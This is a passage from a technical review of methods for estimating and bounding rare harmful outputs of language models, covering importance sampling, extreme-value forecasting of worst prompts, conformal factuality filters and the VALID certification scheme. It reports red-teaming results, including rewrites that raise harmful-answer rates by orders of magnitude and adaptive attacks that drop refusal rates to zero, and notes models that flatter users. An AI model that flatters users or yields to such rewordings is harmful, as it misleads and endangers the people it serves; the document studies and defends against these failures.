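Angell and colleagues use a less safe variant of the original model as the proposal. They tune it on a tenth of the requests and then use it for all of them. With 1,000 draws per request, most of their estimates agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 draws. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 draws are enough for rates around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct draws would include a violation only 5% of the time.

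They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or make up facts in reply to innocent but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

These comparisons leave out requests for which direct sampling found nothing in 10,000 answers. The comparisons therefore support the method for rates down to about 1 in 10,000, but they can't check much lower estimates.

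Because the rates took little compute to estimate, the researchers could study how much the wording of a request affects them. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 requests without trying to make them more effective. The estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the worst rewrite. For Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

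The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so the researchers checked the effect by direct sampling. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The effect is clearly real, although the rewrites don't always mean quite the same thing as the originals. In one published example, the user's original request is about how to "trick" a shop into a refund, and the rewrite leaves out the trickery.

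### Why the estimate gives no upper bound

Suppose the model in the worked example also gives a harmful answer of type C with probability 1 in 10,000. The true violation rate is then 2 in 10,000. If the proposal produces type C only once in 100,000 draws, its weight is 10. A run of 100 draws will miss type C 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, which is half the true rate. About one run in 1,000 will include it and give an estimate of around 10%, which is 500 times too high. The average over all runs is still correct, but a single run will almost always give an estimate that is too low.

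Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v) = \frac{v^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} + \frac{\chi^2}{\rho}\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the proposal's answers that violate the specification. $\chi^2$ measures how far the mix of violations under the proposal differs from the mix under the original model, and is zero if the two mixes are the same. With only types A and B, $\rho$ is 0.4, $\chi^2$ is 0.12 and the bracket equals 1.8. Adding type C raises the bracket to about 25,000. The bracket would be about 5,000 for direct sampling, so the proposal is now five times worse than sampling directly from the original model.

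A tester can't detect this from the samples. If they include only types A and B, the tester sees frequent violations and stable weights, exactly as if type C didn't exist. Yang and colleagues stress that testers cannot use the observed weights to certify that a proposal covers unseen violations.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, produced a similar failure by changing the definition of a violation. They applied the method of Angell and colleagues to a small model that writes children's stories, using a proposal tuned to find very toxic ones. The estimated rate of such stories was off by 3%. They then reused the samples with a lower toxicity threshold. The true rate at that threshold was about 2.9 in 10,000, and the estimate was 58% too low because the proposal had rarely generated the milder stories that now counted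 as violations.

Long answers make the weights unstable even if the proposal covers every type of violation. The weight of an answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \prod_{t} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

If the original model gives each token of an answer a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the answer's weight after 200 tokens includes a factor of about 17,000. A few such answers can determine the estimate, and most runs will contain none of them.

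An upper bound would be possible if some of the draws came from the original model. If each draw comes from the original model or the proposal with equal probability, and the weights use the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 2. But a violation that the proposal never produces can appear only in the draws from the original model, which are about half of the total. With no violations in $n$ draws, a valid upper limit could therefore not be lower than about $6/n$, which is worse than the $3/n$ from direct sampling.

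### A lower bound from Markov's inequality

An importance-sampling estimate does support a lower confidence bound, whatever the weights look like. The estimate is never negative and its average is $v$. Markov's inequality says that such a quantity can reach 20 times its average at most one time in 20, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above $v$:

$$\Pr(\hat v \ge 20v) \le \frac{1}{20}$$

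So with at least 95% confidence, the true rate is above $\hat v/20$. In the worked example, the estimate is 1.02 in 10,000, so the true rate is at least 5 in a million at that confidence. There is no matching upper bound because an unbiased estimate can be far too low nearly every time if it is occasionally far too high.

Splitting the draws into separate batches can give a tighter bound than dividing a single estimate by 20. The chance that five independent estimates all reach $1.82v$ is at most $1/1.82^5$, or 5%, so the lowest of the five, divided by 1.82, is also a valid lower bound. If 100 draws are split into five batches of 20 and the lowest estimate is 6 in 100,000, the bound is 3.3 in 100,000, about six times the bound from a single estimate.

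The bound has to account for any selection among estimates. Angell and colleagues report an estimate of 0.15% for Phi-4 on the worst of 25 rewrites of one request. That rewrite was chosen for its high estimate, so dividing by 20 would be wrong. Dividing by 500 (20 × 25) covers all 25 rewrites at once and gives a lower bound of 3 in a million.

### Reaching rarer events

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events, with proposals they trained for each event. Most of the events were harmless, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in an answer of up to 50 tokens. The true rate of such an event is easy to calculate. For each ordinary answer, one adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the token at each step until it appears, and the average of these sums is the rate, even if the token never appears in any of the answers.

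For a typical event with a rate between one in a billion and one in ten million on the older model GPT-2 Small, 128 draws gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the true rate in 95% of runs. For events with rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method used over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even including the computing used to train the proposal.

The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the method reduced computing by at most a factor of 11. For the most common of these events, with a rate of 0.7%, training the proposal meant that the method needed about 150 times as much computing as direct sampling. The training also relies on a signal that points towards the event, such as the probability of the target word. It isn't obvious what signal would work for an event like "gives dangerous advice".

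Liu and colleagues use a method called weighted ensemble, which needs no proposal. It generates many answers in parallel with the original model and periodically shifts effort toward those that look risky. Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each carry a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look potentially harmful. The method could replace those ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, and keep 500 of the others with a total weight of 0.99. The copies then continue independently. At the end, the weights of the harmful answers add up to the estimate, which is unbiased regardless of how accurately the risky answers were identified.

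On one story prompt with a true rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while the version that used only the toxicity score of the unfinished story was less than half as efficient. Importance sampling also did slightly worse than direct sampling on this prompt, which suggests the savings of 10 to 20 times don't carry over to every setting. But the weighted-ensemble samples remained usable at a lower toxicity threshold, where the best estimate was within about 1% of the true rate.

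Methods from physics can map a whole range of rare outcomes at once. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied how often a model trained on simple children's stories writes something very hard to read. They start from one story, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version in a way that favours high scores for difficulty. If $\phi(y)$ is the score of story $y$, the process eventually samples from

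$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y)}{Z(\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the preference and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A negative $\lambda$ favours difficult stories. Running the process at many values of $\lambda$ and reweighting the results gives an estimate of the original distribution, including its tails.

With about 400 million generated tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below those that direct sampling could measure with the same number of tokens. Many of the hardest stories consisted of repetitions such as "rurururu", to which the model gave surprisingly high probabilities. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some estimates in the far tails changed by nearly their own size, so they trust only the order of magnitude there.

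The method needs a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the rare event. It also changes one story at a time, so it can miss violations that look nothing like those it has found. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their token events, it found none of those with rates below about 1 in 100,000.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A trend can sometimes replace samples of the rare event. Pernice and Aranguri do this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) by blending a model with a less safe variant. At each token, they mix the two models' scores before applying softmax:

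$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{less safe}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model is the less safe variant, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original. They found that once the rate of harmful answers is below one half, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as $\alpha$ rises. They measure the rate at values of $\alpha$ where it is still high enough to sample, fit a line and extend it to $\alpha = 1$.

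For example, if the rate is 10% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.7$, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, and the forecast for the original model is about 3 in 10,000. If the line became twice as steep after 0.7, the true rate would be 1 in 100,000. Nothing guarantees that the line stays straight, and Markov's inequality gives no lower bound here because the forecast isn't an unbiased estimate.

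Pernice and Aranguri tested the method with Qwen 3 4B on harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which requests would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries. Their method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test measures how well a method ranks the requests, not how accurately it estimates their rates of harmful answers. Their version of importance sampling also drew directly from the less safe variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

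### Forecasting the worst query

Developers can also extrapolate from the prompts they have tested to a much larger set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst prompt's violation rate when a model receives many more prompts than the developer has tested. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

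The forecast starts with the violation rate $p_i$ of each prompt in a test set and converts it to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with the rate. It assumes that the share of prompts above a high score $\psi$ falls exponentially:

$$\ln \Pr(\psi_i > \psi) = a\psi + b, \quad a < 0$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is then

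$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

and converting it back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst prompt's violation rate by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a violation rate of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has a rate of $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from $-8$ to $-6$, so the forecast is $10^{-4.5}$ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about $10^{-3.4}$, or 4 in 10,000, for the worst in 100,000.

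The assumption about the tail has some theoretical support. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample approaches one of three families, and the straight line corresponds to the Gumbel family. The argument for choosing Gumbel is an analogy with how training loss falls as a model gets more compute. The forecast will be too low if the true tail of the scores is heavier, and eventually too high if the scores have a ceiling.

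To test the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Estimating true violation rates for so many prompts would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they instead measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

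The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts.

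A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although the rates were much higher and so easier to forecast. The forecast correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst rate was below one half in the test set but above one half among the later prompts.

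Many prompts with low rates can also add up to a serious risk. If the model answers each of $n$ prompts once, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i),$$

which can be close to 1 even if no single $p_i$ is large. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk from 1,000 prompts with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues combined their own estimates with a simpler forecast. If a share $F(\tau)$ of the test prompts have a violation rate of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The forecast matched the results well when they used 30% of their rewritten requests to predict the other 70%. But different rewrites of the same request could end up on both sides of the split, which made the new prompts unusually similar to the tested ones. The formula also gives new prompts no chance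 of exceeding the highest rate in the test set. A forecast based on a fitted tail could help there.

Any forecast of this kind assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test set. That assumption fails when attackers change their prompts in response to the model's answers, or when users find new uses for the model. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and a developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects to receive a billion would have to extrapolate by six.

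Even if the distribution of prompts doesn't change, the ten highest scores can miss the prompts most likely to fail. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time, like the bad prompts of model B in the first section. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The fitted line would then describe only the ordinary prompts. It could forecast a very low worst rate for a deployment of a million prompts, even though about ten of those prompts would be certain to fail.

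## Thresholds calibrated on past data: conformal factuality

The methods described so far measure how often a model fails without changing its answers. In conformal prediction, the developer picks an acceptable error rate and the method adjusts the outputs to meet it, for example by deleting the less certain parts of an answer. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the technique in the 1990s, and its guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks.

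### The 91st smallest of 100 scores

Suppose a program estimates house prices, and its user wants a range that contains the true price at least 90% of the time. The user takes a calibration set of 100 houses that have already sold and that were not used to build the program. Each house gets a score, here the size of the program's error. If the 91st smallest score is £24,000, the range for the next house is the program's estimate plus or minus £24,000.

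The argument works only if the 101 houses, including the new one, are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probability of any outcome. Random draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new house's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101 among all the scores. It is no larger than the 91st smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 91 or lower, which has probability 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest score would give 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of 90%.

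For $n$ calibration items and an error allowance $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. If no two scores are equal, the success rate is $k/(n+1)$, and

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The program's accuracy doesn't appear in this argument. A bad program gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its ranges are wider.

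Guaranteeing a very small error rate requires a lot of data. A 10% error rate requires at least nine calibration items, 1% requires 99, and one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer items, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only valid range includes every price.

### Deleting claims until the rest are correct

A set of possible texts is harder to write down than a range of prices. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid this problem by making the answer vaguer. Their method, conformal factuality, splits an answer into separate claims and deletes the doubtful ones. The specification is that no false claim remains.

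Each claim first gets a confidence score. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five alternative answers to the same question, and the claim's score is the number of those answers that support it. Suppose an answer about a journalist contains four claims: he is Canadian (score 5), he wrote for a national newspaper (4), he was born in 1942 (3) and he won an award (1). If only the birth year is false, deleting every claim with a score of 3 or less leaves a correct answer. The whole answer therefore gets a score of 3, the highest score of any false claim in it.

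With 100 calibration answers and an allowance of 10%, the developer computes this number for each answer and again takes the 91st smallest, after adding small random amounts to break ties. For the next question, the filter deletes every claim at or below that threshold. The chance that no false claim remains is at least 90%, by the rank argument. GPT-4 then merges the remaining claims into prose, and the guarantee assumes that it adds no claims.

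Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They counted a claim as wrong if it was false or they could not verify it. The approximate results were as follows.

| Task | Answers with no wrong claim, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions from Google searches (Natural Questions) | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
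| Competition maths (MATH) | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number $i$ and evaluated one of them wrongly. The filter deleted that step and the wrong total, leaving a correct but unfinished calculation. In another case, the filter deleted an entire biography of a high jumper, and the user got only a suggestion to try a search engine.

Any scoring rule gives a valid guarantee, even one that assigns random scores. With a poor rule, the method has to delete more true claims to remove the false ones.

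### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

An earlier approach keeps answers whole and returns several of them. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, draw answers from the model one at a time. They discard an answer if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set, and they stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. If each answer had a 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, seven draws would give more than a 90% chance of at least one acceptable answer, because the chance that all seven are unacceptable is $0.7^7$, or about 0.08. In practice the chance differs from prompt to prompt and is unknown, so Quach and colleagues calibrate the three thresholds on labelled prompts.

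Their guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the chosen thresholds give a new prompt a set that contains an acceptable answer with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This is stricter than ordinary conformal prediction. With 100 calibration prompts, $\epsilon$ = 10% and $\delta$ = 5%, a single combination of thresholds passes only if it fails on at most four prompts, because a true failure rate of 10% would produce five or fewer failures 5.8% of the time, which exceeds $\delta$. Ordinary conformal prediction would set its threshold at the 91st smallest score, which allows nine failures. Testing many combinations at once requires a further correction.

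Quach and colleagues tried the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 draws per prompt. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop produced sets less than half as large as those produced by drawing a fixed number of answers. The method abstains if no combination of thresholds passes. This is more likely for strict targets, because 20 draws may not include a good answer.

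The user still has to work out which answer in the set is acceptable, and "acceptable" can mean something narrow. For the news summaries, it meant a word-overlap score of at least 0.35 with a human-written summary.

### How a 90% promise can hide a group at 50%

The guarantee of conformal factuality is

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration data, next question}}[\text{no false claim survives}] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

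The probability covers two random draws, and neither of them is the user's own situation.

The first is the draw of the calibration data. A developer calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for every question, so an unlucky calibration set causes too many errors until the threshold is replaced. With 100 independent calibration items and an allowed error rate of 10%, the true success rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto measured a spread of about nine points when they split their 50 answers into halves, though part of that came from testing on only 25 answers. A developer can check a threshold by running it on fresh labelled answers and computing a Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate.

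The other draw is the next question. The promise concerns the average rate over the prompt distribution and gives no per-prompt rate. Suppose 10% of questions are about obscure people, and the filtered answers to those are free of errors only 50% of the time. If the rate for all other questions is 94.4%, the overall rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.944 \approx 0.90,$$

and the 90% promise holds.

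Real gaps between topics are smaller but still large. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold for eight kinds of topic, with a target of 80%. With answers from Gemma-3 12B, the actual rate was 65% for artworks and 88% for films.

### Thresholds that depend on the question

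The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. The rank argument then applies within each group, but the developer needs labelled answers for every group and has to know which group a question belongs to.

Groups can also overlap, as "questions about medicines" and "questions from patients" do. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, handle this by replacing the single threshold with a function of the question's features. They fit the function by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average, and they include the new question in the fit with a range of possible scores. For any finite list of groups $G$ chosen in advance, the result satisfies

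$$\Pr[\text{no false claim survives} \mid \text{question in } G] = 1-\alpha.$$

Each of these probabilities is still an average over calibration sets and over the questions in the group. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the rate for every question unless it returns almost nothing.

Rubashevskii and colleagues use part of the calibration data to train a small network that predicts a suitable threshold from the wording of the prompt, so they don't need a list of groups. They divide every score by this prediction, which makes easy and hard prompts more comparable, and then use the rest of the calibration data to set a single threshold for the rescaled scores. These are some of the results for Gemma, again with a target of 80%.

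| Topic | Error-free answers, one threshold | Error-free answers, adaptive | Claims deleted, one threshold | Claims deleted, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| Films | 88% | 80% | 85% | 81% |

Across all eight topics, the average distance from the target fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9. This improvement is an experimental result, because the theorem behind the method covers only the overall rate. The table also shows that both versions delete more than three quarters of the text, which is a bigger problem.

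### Emptied answers

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. Suppose a filter meets a 90% target by emptying 40 of every 100 answers. Only 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%, are free of errors. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend reporting both the share of answers that keep at least one claim and the success rate among those answers. They gave the models a reference text containing the relevant facts, but at high targets the filter still deleted most of the true claims.

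Better confidence scores let the filter keep more claims. Cherian and colleagues trained a combination of four scoring rules on medical questions, and at a 90% target it kept 39% of the claims, compared with 24% for the score based on alternative answers. They also proposed lowering the guaranteed probability when a question is hard. For each medical question, their method chooses a probability that should allow about 70% of the claims to be kept, and shows it to the user. When GPT-3.5 was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% filter deleted almost all of its answer, while a 63% filter kept nearly all of it. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured rates well.

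Noh, Lee and colleagues object that a doctor or lawyer may need a fixed, low error rate. Their *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) introduces MACI, which combines confidence scores from three language models. It ranks the claims by confidence and keeps adding them while the product of their estimated probabilities of being true stays above a threshold, with a separate threshold for each group. If the three best claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, the product falls from 0.99 to 0.96 and then to 0.86, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep two of them. MACI sometimes adds one more claim at random to avoid being too strict. The table shows the share of claims that each method kept.

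| Method | Medical questions, 80% target | Medical questions, 90% | Medical questions, 95% | Biographies, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 6% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Cherian and colleagues, fixed target | 56% | 31% | 18% | 11% |
| MACI | 71% | 50% | 30% | 25% |

MACI kept the most text and was usually within a percentage point or so of the target in each group. But even MACI deleted three quarters of the claims in the biographies at a 90% target. The original method did far worse here than in the paper that introduced it, where half of the claims in the biographies survived at an 80% target. The two studies used different answers and labels, so the amount of text that survives in one study is a poor guide to how much will survive in another. Many of the answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a newer model that makes fewer mistakes would probably lose less text.

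Deleting claims one by one can also ruin an argument. "Setting these equal gives $p = 8$" is useless without the two equations before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) builds a graph of which claims depend on which and keeps a claim only together with its supporting steps. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this method assumes someone knows the true dependencies.

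Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, keep or discard whole answers instead of cutting them up. They sample 20 answers to a prompt, multiply the confidence scores of the claims in each one, and discard the answers whose product falls below a calibrated threshold. The system either picks one of the remaining answers at random or abstains. Before any answers are discarded, abstaining has a weight of 10% and the 20 answers share the other 90%. The system therefore abstains 10% of the time if all 20 answers remain, 31% of the time if five remain, and always if none do.

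On maths problems with strict targets, choosing among 20 samples produced many more complete solutions than deleting claims did. On biographies, it led to more refusals, and the judge, GPT-5.4, rated heavily edited answers above refusals. The biographies it did produce were also slightly less likely to be entirely correct. When a model lacks information about a person, all 20 samples are likely to contain errors, so choosing among them can't help much.

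### Limiting the average loss

"No false claim" is a harsh standard for a long answer. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) generalises the method from a yes-or-no error to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of important facts that an answer leaves out. Let $\ell_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration item $i$ when the filter has setting $\lambda$, with larger values being more cautious. The developer picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

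$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \le \alpha,$$

and the expected loss on the next item is then at most $\alpha$. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on that item. With 100 items and a 10% limit, the losses may add up to at most 9.1. If each loss is 0 or 1, that means nine failures, which leads back to the 91st smallest score.

The items must again be exchangeable, and the loss must never rise when the setting becomes more cautious. The share of false claims among those kept can violate the second condition. If one of four claims is false, deleting a true claim raises the share from 25% to 33%. Emmenegger and colleagues solve a similar problem by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This replacement never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but it makes the method somewhat more cautious.

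A limit on average loss is also a weaker guarantee than conformal factuality. *IntroConformal* (2026) aims to limit the expected share of false claims in answers about images. A 10% limit would allow every ten-claim answer to contain one false claim, whereas a 90% conformal factuality guarantee would require nine in ten answers to contain none. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) partly addresses this weakness by limiting the average loss over the worst cases instead of over all cases.

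### Labels and changing questions

Every claim in every calibration answer needs a label. In the tests by Rubashevskii and colleagues, answers had roughly 25 claims each, so 100 calibration answers would need about 2,500 labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels from paid crowd workers. Later studies mostly use a judge. Cherian and colleagues had a language model compare the claims in 8,516 biographies with passages from Wikipedia. With any judge, the guarantee applies to the judge's labels, not to whether the claims are true. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on only 40 claims and found that most of its errors were true claims marked as false, which makes a filter too strict.

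The guarantee no longer holds when the new questions or answers don't resemble the calibration set. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on labelled GPT-4 outputs and applied them to answers from small open models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on maths. In another test, they replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Putting enough false claims into the calibration set too restored it, but the filters then removed every claim from far more answers.

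If the developer can see the new questions, reweighting the calibration data partly fixes the problem. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easy medical questions and tested it on hard ones, with a target success rate of 80%. The rates in three groups, ordered from low to high risk of false claims, were 68%, 65% and 77%. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets of questions apart and used it to resample the calibration data, so that questions like the hard ones appeared more often. The rates became 76%, 84% and 75%. The group furthest below the target improved most, but the other two still missed it.

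Reweighting also needs a stable set of new questions to imitate, and an attacker who keeps changing the prompt doesn't provide one.

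## A bound that holds for every prompt: VALID

A model that does well in safety tests can still fail against an attacker who adapts to its defences. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested four defences on three open models with 50 harmful requests. The defended models often refused more than 90% of the requests when the attacker could not see the defence. When the attacker could optimise a prompt against the whole defended system, the refusal rate fell to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defence, and to 2% in the other.

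In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) propose a limit on unwanted answers that holds for every prompt. They designed it for chatbots with a narrow job, such as a health assistant that should never help with tax fraud. Their method, VALID, learns the permitted subject from examples, so it doesn't need the exact rule for what is allowed that a grammar mask or a proof checker would.

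### Two models and a threshold

VALID combines a large general model $L$ with a small guide model $G$, which its developers train from scratch on the permitted subject alone. For a prompt $x$, it works as follows:

1. The large model draws an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, which has probability $L(y \mid x)$.
2. The guide computes $G(y)$, the probability that it would write the same text without seeing any prompt.
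3. VALID returns the answer if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where the developer chooses $k$.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again. After $T$ failures it abstains.

The ratio is like the weights in importance sampling, but here it determines whether the user sees the answer. Under a guide trained on medical text, a paragraph about asthma is fairly likely, so the ratio is small, while instructions for tax fraud are extremely unlikely, so the ratio is huge.

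The threshold grows with the length of the answer because the ratio does. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the large model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in a permitted answer and 0.01 in an off-topic one, so each token multiplies the ratio by 2 in a permitted answer and by 10 in an off-topic one. A permitted answer of four tokens then has a ratio of 16, higher than the ratio of 10 for an off-topic answer of one token. No fixed threshold can separate the two kinds of answer at every length, but a threshold that grows by $k$ bits per token can, for any $k$ between 1 and 3.3.

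### Why no prompt can beat the bound

In a single round, VALID can return $y$ only if the large model draws it and it passes the test. If $y$ fails the test, the probability of returning it is zero. If it passes, then $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, because that is what passing means. The probability is therefore at most $2^{kN} G(y)$ in either case, and $T$ rounds can multiply it by at most $T$. Writing $M$ for the whole system,

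$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the large model contains a backdoor, because the proof assumes nothing about that model's training. The proof does require the program to draw tokens with the probabilities used in the test.

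Consider an answer of 50 tokens, with $k = 4$ and $T = 1$. If the guide gives each token a probability of $2^{-6}$, or 1 in 64, then $G(y) = 2^{-300}$ and the bound is $2^{200} \times 2^{-300} = 2^{-100}$, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For a permitted answer of the same length whose tokens each have probability $2^{-3}$, the bound is $2^{200} \times 2^{-150} = 2^{50}$, which restricts nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The bound restricts an answer only when the guide's probability per token is below $2^{-k}$, here 1 in 16, and it then gets tighter as answers get longer.

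Under this rule, the usual attacks also make rejection more likely. Emde and colleagues give the example "The cow drinks milk", which they assume is off-topic. A prompt that tells the model to repeat the sentence makes it almost certain under $L$, which raises the ratio and leads VALID to reject the sentence. A vaguer prompt, such as asking which animal drinks milk, makes the sentence less likely, so VALID might accept it. An attacker who wants to get a particular unwanted text past the test therefore has to find a prompt that makes the large model fairly unlikely to write it.

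### One unwanted answer and all unwanted answers

The theorem bounds the probability of one exact string, which Emde and colleagues call an atomic certificate. Their domain certificate applies the same limit $\epsilon$ to every string in a set $F$ of unwanted answers. Neither one limits the violation rate, which is the total probability of all the strings in $F$. Adding up the bounds for unwanted answers of a single length $N$ gives

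$$\Pr[y \in F_N \mid x] \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F_N),$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the total probability that the guide gives to those answers. This is useful only if $G(F_N)$ is less than $2^{-kN}/T$. In the example, the guide would have to give all unwanted 50-token answers together less than $2^{-200}$, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

Suppose an unwanted answer has 50 positions with four possible wordings at each, giving $4^{50} = 2^{100}$ versions. If the guide assigns each version a probability of $2^{-300}$, the bound on each version's probability is $2^{-100}$, and the bounds add up to 1. If the large model samples uniformly from these versions, each has probability $2^{-100}$ and passes the test. The system would then always give an unwanted answer while satisfying a domain certificate of $2^{-100}$.

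Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the sum, because the set is enormous and hard to describe, so they certify a finite list of sample off-topic answers instead. They suggest $\epsilon \approx 10^{-9}$ for a service that gets ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from such a list per year. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so this $\epsilon$ is about right for a single string. If the list has 1,000 strings, the same certificate for each one allows up to 315 such answers a year in total.

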